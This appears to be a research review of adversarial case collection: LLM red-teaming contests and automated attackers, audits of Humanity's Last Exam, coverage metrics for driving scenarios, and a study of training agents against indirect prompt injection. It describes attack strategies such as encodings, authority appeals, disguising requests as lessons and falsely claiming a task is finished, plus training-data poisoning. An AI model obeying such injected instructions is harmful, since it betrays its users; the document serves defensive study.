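| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked about as reliably on other models as on the original target, while attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on the most robust one. The researchers suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another possible reason is that players adapted successful attacks from one model to the next, so the few that eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 may already have worked elsewhere. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks.

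A developer who wants cases for a strong model should therefore let players attack a strong model. Easier targets produce more successes for the same effort, but many of those are useless for training the stronger model. Because the researchers took up to nine attacks from each combination, their selection contains more attacks on weak models, with 344 that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5.

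Running the same attacks on every model also removes some of the effects of uneven effort. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, failing on 2.5% of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest by a wide margin in the contest, but on the shared attacks it failed less often (45%) than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its poor result in the contest may partly reflect which attacks players used on it.

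Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earlier contest, where attacks that succeeded against robust models generally worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. A single attack could therefore cause many agents to fail at once, even if different businesses run them.

### How contest data reaches testing and training

The Tensor Trust team published its data and the game's source code, so anyone can train or test on them. But a model may have seen the attacks during training, which would inflate its test score.

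Gray Swan keeps more of its data private. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest for a benchmark with a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from training on the test. These attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and in nearly every scenario for most models with ten. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

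After the late-2025 contest, the organisers published the testing software and only 95 attacks, all of which had beaten Qwen but none of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on models free to download. The full data went to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Restricting the data limits misuse but prevents outside researchers from checking how the companies use it.

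Developers have used human attacks in training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes rewarding models for resisting attacks from people, other models and real use as a common method. According to the paper, collections of these attacks are small, so models learn to resist the particular attacks in them but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. No developer appears to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on contest attacks with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

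OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026, on the human attacks from the late-2025 contest. The model resisted all but one, which a human reviewer judged to be a scoring mistake. But new attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker wrote for the same scenarios still succeeded a little under 4% of the time. Within about eight months, replaying the saved attacks no longer revealed weaknesses that a new search could find.

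Organizers therefore have to repeat contests with new players or new scenarios. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for indirect injection, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

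Finding players is getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, which could also make future data less dependent on a few experts.

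### Whether automated attackers now do this better

To address the shortage of attackers, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model that learned to attack by competing against other models as they learned to defend themselves. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios from the late-2025 contest, compared with 13% for human players. Sam Toyer, first author of the Tensor Trust paper, is also one of GPT-Red's lead authors.

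OpenAI built its own copy of the contest, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red and the human attackers therefore faced the same or nearly the same scenarios. They also had the same target, an older OpenAI model called GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red could test draft after draft on GPT-5.1 and study the responses before submitting a final attack. Human players could also try repeatedly, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have given both sides the same number of attempts. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts first. Part of the 84% therefore comes from repeated testing rather than from GPT-Red's training.

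The 13% figure is also hard to reconcile with the contest data. It can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded against GPT-5.1. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built contains 109 successful human attacks on that model, with no more than nine from any scenario, so the attacks must come from at least 13 scenarios. That is nearly a third of all 41, and the share would be higher if GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second of the two main waves, did not appear in every scenario.

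The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, so 13% may be an average over individual human attacks. In that case, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's refined final attacks with typical human ones. Comparing GPT-Red with the best human attack in each scenario would narrow the gap, although GPT-Red's success rate might still be higher. GPT-5.1 also received fewer attempts than any other model in the contest, so people may have missed some attacks that would have worked.

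OpenAI measured all of this itself, using its own attacker, model and copy of the contest. An outside group could answer much of the question by giving GPT-Red and a panel of experienced players the same number of attempts on a model neither had attacked before. It would then count the scenarios in which each side succeeded at least once.

GPT-Red can produce far more training data than a contest can. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the model now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user, and that its ordinary abilities were unaffected. GPT-5.6 did worse against the strongest indirect attacks and on kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests.

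GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that then tested it. KataGo, the Go program, also beat the attackers it had trained against but usually lost to a new one. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against the finished model.

Automated attackers can also become repetitive, like the contest players who reused one template. When OpenAI trained early versions against a single model, they often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many different models produced more variety. A public contest could also encourage variety by paying less for each repeated use of a known attack.

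GPT-Red also depends on people to set its task. For its training, OpenAI's researchers chose the kinds of environment, the part the attacker could change and the harmful result it should aim for. People also wrote the contest scenarios on which it beat human players. In a footnote, OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues say that this result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considered. Arena contests give players little chance to show this, since the organisers supply the scenarios. A contest would make better use of both players and automated attackers if it paid players to invent new scenarios and let an automated attacker search each one for failures.

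## Biases found when collected cases are audited

Contest records show how players behave. Researchers audit the finished collection to find out how that behaviour affects the data. They recheck its answers, retrain models on parts of it or invite different people to add to it. Most of these audits cover questions and prompts, but similar biases could enter a collection of driving scenes.

### Cases chosen against one system

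Suppose driving systems A and B each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenes, but both fail in only 10 of the same scenes. If players build a test by attacking A and collect the 100 scenes it fails, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although neither system is better overall. If players do the same with B, the scores are reversed.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) objects to adversarially collected benchmarks partly because researchers can top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes instead of fewer. The test doesn't contain the cases that would expose the new mistakes. It also leaves out whatever the target system already does well. If the target system never runs a red light, players earn nothing for scenes with red lights, and the test can't reveal that another system runs them.

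Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this distortion with 18 language models and four existing datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, then deleted the test questions that these classifiers usually got right, which left a test tailored to that model's weaknesses. They ranked all 18 models on every tailored test.

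On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. On the test tailored to the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. Model rankings changed from one tailored test to the next. Almost every model ranked lower on the test tailored to itself, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. Noise explains some of the changes in ranking, because a few questions can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%, but it doesn't explain this pattern.

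In that experiment, a program selected from existing questions. There is less evidence on cases that people wrote. Phang and colleagues tested their models on ANLI, the three rounds of human attacks that Sinha and colleagues later trained a program to imitate. RoBERTa-Large, the target system in the last two rounds, scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored close to chance. The first round, which people wrote against the older BERT-Large, was easier for the stronger models. However, only two of the models in the study had been targets for human writers.

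Defenders of adversarial collection accept that the cases age and propose replacing them. When announcing ANLI, Meta AI (2020) argued that benchmarks should not be static targets and that people should keep writing new cases against the best current models. Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, would also keep testing on every earlier round. This helps catch a system that loses an old skill, but only if some earlier target model lacked that skill. For example, if every target model could already stop at red lights, no round contains a test of it.

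Bowman and Dahl allow for a different kind of contest, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. They would combine these contests with regular testing on ordinary cases. The time contractors needed to defeat Redwood Research's story filter is one measure of how hard failures are to find.

Another remedy is to select cases against several systems at once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. A short-answer question qualified only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all failed it. These models later scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Grok 2, which was not used in the selection, scored 3.0%, so the questions were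 about as hard for at least one outside model. They may still favour a model that works very differently from all four.

How much this bias matters depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults in its own car wants cases that make that car fail, but a regulator comparing two companies' cars would get a misleading answer from scenes that players had built against only one of them.

### Recognising the writer

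In many collections, a few people write most of the cases, and each has habits. One player might always hide a child behind a white van. A system trained on that player's scenes could learn to brake for white vans, and would then do well on a test that included more of that player's scenes.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this effect in three datasets that crowdworkers had written without trying to fool a model. The first experiment added the identity of each question's writer to the input of the language model BERT. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the writer's identity should be irrelevant to the answer. The increase was statistically significant for two of the datasets.

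BERT could also identify some writers from the text alone. For the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, it scored from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means that it found all of a writer's questions and attributed no others to that writer.

Geva and colleagues then trained BERT without the questions of five occasional writers and tested it on those questions. They did this for five different groups of writers and compared each result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 people, accuracy was lower than on the random split for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. Each group wrote few questions, only about 44 for the group with the 23-point drop, so the exact figures are unreliable. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

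To check whether the excluded writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each writer's questions from the test data to the training data. They removed other examples to keep the amount of training data the same. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. If the questions had been hard for everyone, a few examples of the writer's style would not have helped so much. In MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 people, the change was marginal.

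Geva and colleagues recommend splitting the data by writer. This gives a less inflated score, but the system still learns the writers' habits. The split also fails if one person plays under several names and appears on both sides.

Adversarial collection could reduce the problem or make it worse. Wallace and colleagues found fewer accidental clues to the answer in attacks than in ordinary claims, since players lose when a model can guess the answer from their habits. But the contest player who wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks had an incentive to keep a habit that worked. Contest organisers know who wrote each attack, so repeating the experiments of Geva and colleagues on contest data would show which effect is stronger.

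### Who was playing

Splitting the data by writer can't supply cases that none of the writers would think of. Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge that Google ran with several universities and companies, shows how such cases can be missed. Volunteers looked for text prompts that seem harmless but cause an image generator to produce a harmful picture. For example, a request for a person sleeping in a pool of red paint can produce what looks like a dead body.

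The first round ran from July to October 2023 and collected about 1,500 submissions. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that more than 70% of the participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. For the second round, the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria, ran online sessions and offered prizes for reaching milestones. This time 83 of the 111 participants came from sub-Saharan Africa, representing 14 countries.

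These participants found problems by using words that a filter built around English may not recognise, such as "damu", which is Swahili for blood. They also disagreed with outsiders about what counts as a failure. One prompt in Nigerian Pidgin produced a picture of a cat's eye that some participants considered potentially unsafe, because people in their communities associate cats with witchcraft. A checker from another country would probably have rejected the submission as a mistake.

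The recruitment changed who took part more than it changed the language of the prompts. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages, although others mentioned local groups or used local slang. The organisers also set themes for the second round, including prompts in native languages, so the new material came partly from the instructions. Aroyo and Smith-Loud give examples of failures specific to the region but do not count the new kinds of failure.

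Singapore's government has run two challenges that compare languages more directly. In the first, held in 2024, participants looked for harmful stereotypes in language models' responses in English and regional languages. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the second, held in January 2026. More than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make simulated AI applications reveal hidden text. They attempted seven tasks in English and the same seven in a language of their own country.

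IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated how often each succeeded:

| How the attack worked | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the request in wording or dialect the application misunderstood | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Using unusual characters or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appealing to politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
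| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that the applications were more vulnerable in regional languages across most types of attack. The table clearly supports this for two types, but appeals to custom and authority worked better in English, and the rates for the last type are almost equal. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the tasks were the same in both languages and a player who had solved one in English already had an idea of how to solve it in Thai or Korean. In one of IMDA's examples, an application gave only vague hints in response to an English request but revealed the password when a Cambodian player asked in Khmer. The Khmer request was also more cleverly disguised, as a language lesson, and IMDA acknowledges that this may have helped.

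Weaknesses in one language did not reliably carry over to others. The Vietnamese team solved its easy tasks within 30 minutes. It then tried the same approach with Vietnamese prompts on applications set up for other languages, including Malay, and did much worse. An organiser therefore can't assume that adding players who speak one new language will expose weaknesses in the others.

Recruiting from more places also has limits. Each Singapore team had five people nominated by a partner institute, and everyone attended the same training session on attacking AI applications, so the teams differed in language but may have started from similar ideas. For driving, the organiser would need to recruit by road experience as well as by country. A player who rides a motorbike through Hanoi every day would probably build different junctions from a Vietnamese software engineer who takes the train.

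### What the score rewards

Players also concentrate on whatever earns points most cheaply, such as the harmless web pages in *Beat the Machine*.

Humanity's Last Exam is an example of a rule that let in the wrong kind of difficulty, and of an attempt to correct it. Its organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, even if the question won no money. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of the resulting questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers.

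The rules banned questions that people could answer with a quick web search. But the automatic check only tested whether models failed, so a question about an obscure fact could pass as easily as a difficult problem. After release, the organisers ran the questions on models with and without search tools. They flagged each question that a model answered correctly only when it could search, checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

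Phan and colleagues report that model scores were similar before and after this correction. That is weak evidence of how common such questions were, because a model that scored 8% would rise only to 8.9% if the organisers removed a tenth of the questions, all of which it had failed.

In simulated driving, the equivalent of a searchable question is a scene that makes a camera-only system fail but not a car that also has lidar and a detailed map. The developer could rerun every failure on the fully equipped car and pay only for the scenes where it still fails.

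The Singapore challenge's scoring rule discouraged easy successes. The first player to solve a task received full points, and the task's value fell as more players solved it. This gave players a reason to attempt tasks that few others could solve, but a player could still use the same trick on all seven tasks. Awarding fewer points for repeated tricks would discourage this, but someone would have to decide when two attacks are the same.

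### How selecting failures collects wrong answers

Each case has a key, the answer recorded as correct. When a key is wrong, a system that gives the right answer appears to fail, so a search for failures also collects cases with wrong keys.

Suppose players write 1,000 questions, and 2% of them, or 20, have wrong answer keys. The model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly and fails 49. If the model's answer never matches a wrong key, the game records 69 failures. Twenty of these, or 29%, are the players' mistakes.

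The problem gets worse as the model improves. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys and a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, wrong keys make up this share of the recorded failures:

e / [e + (1 − e) × (1 − a)]

With 2% of keys wrong, the result is:

| Model's accuracy | Real failures | Wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
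| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 20 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 20 | 95% |

A quality check that was good enough in the first round may therefore be too weak a few rounds later, and training on the failures would then teach the system mostly wrong answers. Safety-critical systems need to be far more than 99% accurate. For a system that is 99.9% accurate, no more than about one answer key in 9,000 could be wrong if wrong keys are to account for less than a tenth of its recorded failures.

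In driving, a wrong key might be a scoring program that requires the car to stop for a traffic light controlling a different lane. The program records a failure when the car correctly drives on. Unlike an unsolvable scene, this one has a safe response.

In the 95% example, all 20 wrong keys are among the 69 recorded failures, so experts can find them by checking those 69 cases instead of all 1,000. The experts should answer each question themselves before seeing the key or the model's answer, because either could influence their judgment.

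Checking can't fix questions that have no single right answer. In the tests that Phang and colleagues built, the five people who labelled each question agreed least on those left after filtering with stronger models. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers suggest collecting more opinions on them and scoring a model on how well it predicts the range of human answers. For a self-driving car, the scorer could instead accept any of several safe manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes.

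### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam selected strongly for questions that models failed, but its check of the answer keys was limited. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. About 19% of contributors' attempts defeated the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong keys, and all of these passed the automatic check, more than a quarter of the questions reaching reviewers would have had wrong keys.

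In 2025 the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human review and AI analysis. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked. The match with the 29% in the worked example is a coincidence.

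Phan and colleagues had already run two audits before releasing the benchmark. They had experts review 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the benchmark, and then had another 300 reviewed. Question authors could defend their answers. The experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. Following FutureHouse's proposal, Phan and colleagues later ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's method.

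They give several reasons for not relying on a single reviewer. Sometimes one expert knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer the others had doubted. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory work, which a literature search may not confirm. In some multiple-choice questions, the correct option is only the most plausible of those offered.

These are good reasons to think 29% is too high, but even at 18%, nearly one answer in five is in dispute. Letting authors defend their answers can keep correct questions from being removed, but authors also have an interest in keeping their questions in. And if an answer depends on an unpublished experiment, nobody outside that laboratory can easily tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong, which is a serious weakness in a test even when the answer is right.

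The benchmark's organisers had also invited the public to report errors after release and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly. A larger revision came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and listed the other 689 as uncertain.

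The team accepted 27% of the questions unchanged. It accepted a question only when it saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and its list of faults includes formatting errors and flaws in the written explanations, so the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong keys. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions or keys were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or key had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up roughly a quarter of the benchmark. This estimate is similar to FutureHouse's figure, but it covers more subjects and includes faulty questions as well as wrong keys.

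But the higher scores don't prove the corrections are right. Models helped find suspect questions and propose repairs, so the new answer keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues say that human experts made the final decisions and that two outside teams proposed repairs independently, which reduces this risk. A stronger test would be to have experts who had seen neither version answer a sample of the corrected questions.

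### Deliberate sabotage

All of these biases can arise even when every player is honest. Open collection also lets a dishonest contributor plant training examples that make a system misbehave in situations the contributor chooses.

Organisers of these collections have mostly screened contributors. Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to give their names and institutions, and its auditors treated a low acceptance rate as a warning sign. The Singapore challenge admitted only people its partner institutes had nominated. These measures also help with ordinary quality control, but a patient saboteur could pass them by submitting good cases first.

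Checking cases one at a time has a similar weakness, because each planted case may look valid and do harm only in combination with others. Limiting how many cases each player can contribute reduces the damage one person can do, if that person can't open more accounts. For a safety-critical system, the developer could also train a second version without the cases of a large or unfamiliar contributor and investigate any situation where the two behave differently.

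## How coverage of player-made cases can be measured

Auditing the cases players submitted can reveal faults in them, but not which situations are missing. To look for those, a developer needs to measure coverage, and the result depends on what the developer counts as a kind of situation.

One approach is to list the kinds of case before collecting any, for example every combination of road, weather, road user and manoeuvre. Another is to collect cases first and then group similar ones, by hand or with a clustering program. A list shows which kinds have no cases yet, but *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that predefined tags can't detect scenarios that none of them describes. Grouping can reveal a kind that nobody expected, such as failures beside mirrored shopfronts, but only after a player has built one.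 It can't show which kinds are missing, because every group contains at least one collected case.

Whole driving scenes are also difficult to group. Ding and colleagues note that grouping can be inaccurate because a scene usually combines several simpler events. They describe a method that first splits recorded driving into these events, which makes similar scenes easier to match.

### Filling a grid

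Suppose a developer describes each scene by four factors with two values each. The road is a junction or a straight, the weather is dry or rainy, the other road user is a pedestrian or a car, and that road user either crosses the target car's path or stops in its lane. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. Players build 1,000 scenes, which fall into only five of them:

| Road | Weather | Road user | Manoeuvre | Scenes |
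|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Dry | Pedestrian | Crosses | 500 |
| Junction | Dry | Car | Crosses | 300 |
| Junction | Rain | Pedestrian | Crosses | 100 |
| Straight | Dry | Pedestrian | Crosses | 60 |
| Straight | Dry | Car | Stops | 40 |

The developer could report three very different figures for this collection:

| What the developer counts | Filled | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
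| Single values, such as rain | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs of values, such as rain with a pedestrian | 19 | 24 | 79% |
| Full combinations | 5 | 16 | 31% |

Counting pairs, or larger sets of values, is called combinatorial coverage. Pairs are useful because their number grows much more slowly than the number of cells. Ten factors of five values each give almost 9.8 million cells but only 1,125 pairs, and every scene fills 45 of those pairs. In the small example, two more scenes would fill all five missing pairs: a car stopping on a straight road in the rain, and a pedestrian stopping at a dry junction.

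A collection that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that needs three. After those two additions, the collection contains cars in the rain, cars crossing, and pedestrians crossing in the rain, but no car crossing in the rain. Counting triples would reveal this gap, but covering them all would take more scenes.

Coverage also treats a common kind and a rare one alike, so it can't replace importance weights when the developer wants a failure rate.

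### How full a real collection is

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, applied a grid to HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also used 18 tags, such as "truck" or "accelerating", which gave 180 combinations of category and tag.

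The measure sets a target of n scenarios for each cell. A cell's score is its number of scenarios divided by n, capped at 1, and coverage is the average score across cells. The cell with the fewest scenarios had 12, so coverage was 100% with n at 10, but that cell would score only 0.12 with n at 100.

Choosing n is a separate problem. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the error remaining in a probability distribution fitted to the data. This estimate can help show whether more scenarios of the same kind would add much, but the error never reaches zero, so it doesn't give developers a percentage that can reach 100%.

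The 100% figure applies only to the chosen grid, which has no tags for pedestrians, junctions or rain. In the 2024 study, the researchers therefore also checked the list of categories against the recordings, and found that only about 75% of recorded moments belonged to at least one of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised this to 100%. But the researchers warn that two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on any other road" would also cover every moment, while missing important details.

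A developer could run the same check on player cases by counting how many failures fit a category on the list. If a quarter of them fit none, the list needs new categories. The number of failures alone doesn't measure coverage, because nobody knows how many exist.

Pooling data can fill cells that one developer would leave empty. De Gelder argues in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* that no single party can collect all the real-world data that scenario-based testing needs. Safety Pool, a database led by the University of Warwick, combines scenarios from different organisations and lets developers search them by operating conditions. A larger pool isn't necessarily more complete, since ten companies may all contribute scenarios on dry motorways. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes another scenario database, adds that developers can argue that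 a database is complete only if they know its application. For example, a lorry that drives only between motorway depots needs different scenarios from a city taxi.

### Estimating what is missing

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. It requires only a way to group the collected cases by kind, not a list of all possible kinds.

Suppose players have made 1,000 cases, and 40 kinds of case appear exactly once. If the developer removes one case at random, its kind will be missing from the other 999 only if that kind is one of the 40, so the chance is 40/1,000, or 4%. The next case players make has about the same chance of being a new kind, provided it comes from the same players working in the same way.

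Let qᵢ be the probability that a player produces kind i. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in N cases is the sum of N × qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives the sum of qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that the Nth case belongs to a kind absent from the previous N − 1 cases.

The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing, since the 4% could be spread over 40 rare kinds or 4,000 even rarer ones. It also applies only to the distribution of cases that players build. If no player ever builds a scene with low sun on a wet road, the estimate can fall almost to zero while that kind is still missing. A new prize or a new group of players may also produce kinds that the old estimate didn't account for.

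Repetition can make the estimate look better without any new exploration. If one player adds 1,000 copies of a familiar trick, the 40 cases seen only once become 40 out of 2,000, and the estimate drops to 2%, even though the other players are still just as likely to find something new. Counting players instead of cases is safer. If there are 100 players and 40 kinds that only one player found, removing a player would lose 0.4 kinds on average, so the next similar player should add about 0.4 new kinds.

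This would help show whether players were still finding new kinds of cases in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, where successes stayed roughly proportional to attempts.

A related calculation shows how many cases a developer needs to find rare kinds of case. *Assessing the Completeness* describes a method by Hauer and colleagues that treats scenarios as draws from an urn. If a kind makes up 0.1% of cases, the chance of missing it in n cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing all of ten such kinds, the developer needs about 5,300 cases. For player-made cases, the 0.1% must be the rate at which players build that kind, not how often it occurs on the road.

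### Where one kind ends and another begins

All these figures depend on where the developer draws the category boundaries. Suppose 30 of the 40 single cases show a child running out from behind a vehicle and differ only in its make. If the developer merges them into one kind, only 10 single cases remain and the estimate falls from 4% to 1%. If the developer counts every small difference as a new kind, all 1,000 cases are unique and the estimate is 100%.

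*AutoPI* (2026) shows the same effect in attacks on language-model agents. One automated attacker's successful attacks cover 31 of 34 listed techniques (91%), but only 78 of 132 finer sub-techniques (59%). Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so the paper compares attackers at equal sample size. Otherwise, a contest with more attempts could look more varied simply because it was larger.

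A useful grouping for training would put cases together if the same retraining fixes them. If retraining on children behind white vans also prevents collisions with children behind blue lorries, those cases can count as one kind. Otherwise, counting them together hides a gap in coverage. Checking every grouping this way would take a lot of retraining, but a developer could test the most doubtful ones. The developer should also settle the groupings before comparing collections, so that it can't pick the ones that favour its own collection.

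### Comparing two groups of players

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. A developer can similarly estimate the total number of cases by having two groups of players work separately and counting the cases that both groups find.

Suppose group A finds 60 kinds of failure, group B finds 50, and 30 appear in both lists. Group B found half of the kinds that A found. If B is equally likely to find the kinds that A missed, its 50 kinds should be about half of the total, which gives 100. The general formula is

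estimated total = kinds found by A × kinds found by B / kinds found by both

The two groups have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different kinds, so about 20 are still missing.

This calculation usually overestimates coverage when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 120 kinds of failure, and 20 are so obvious that both groups always find them. Of the other 100, group A finds 40 and group B finds 30, with 12 in common. The totals are again 60 and 50, but the overlap is 32, so the formula gives about 94 kinds instead of 120.

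Groups that learn the same tricks also overlap too much. The teams in Singapore's 2026 challenge, for example, attended the same training session. Groups with different interests can overlap too little. If motorcyclists build junctions in Hanoi and lorry drivers build German motorways, they may share few kinds of case, making the estimate far too high. Comparing two groups also can't show how many kinds neither could build.

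The results in *AutoPI* allow a rough check because the full list of 34 techniques is known. Its attacker covered 31 techniques, three other attackers together covered 28, and 25 appeared in both sets. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35. The estimate is close to the true total, but the test is easy because the two sets together contained all 34 techniques.

### When more attacks trained a weaker defence

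Coverage matters for training if a system learns little from repeated versions of the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using programs, rather than human players, to attack language-model agents through indirect prompt injection.

Two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, targeted the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain a separate copy of the model on each set of successful attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

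They then tested each copy on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods, two of which could rewrite their attacks about 250 times per task. Under whichever method worked best, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other model failed on 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

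He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with supervised training, in which the agent imitates correct actions. They also built a third attacker that earned extra reward for successful attacks using new strategies. The table gives the number of tasks out of 40 on which each retrained model failed at worst:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | Attacks rewarded for new strategies |
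|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is larger than two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. They differed greatly in size on Qwen3-4B, where the two training methods gave opposite results. The study is therefore good evidence that a bigger collection may not help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

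He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these depend on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

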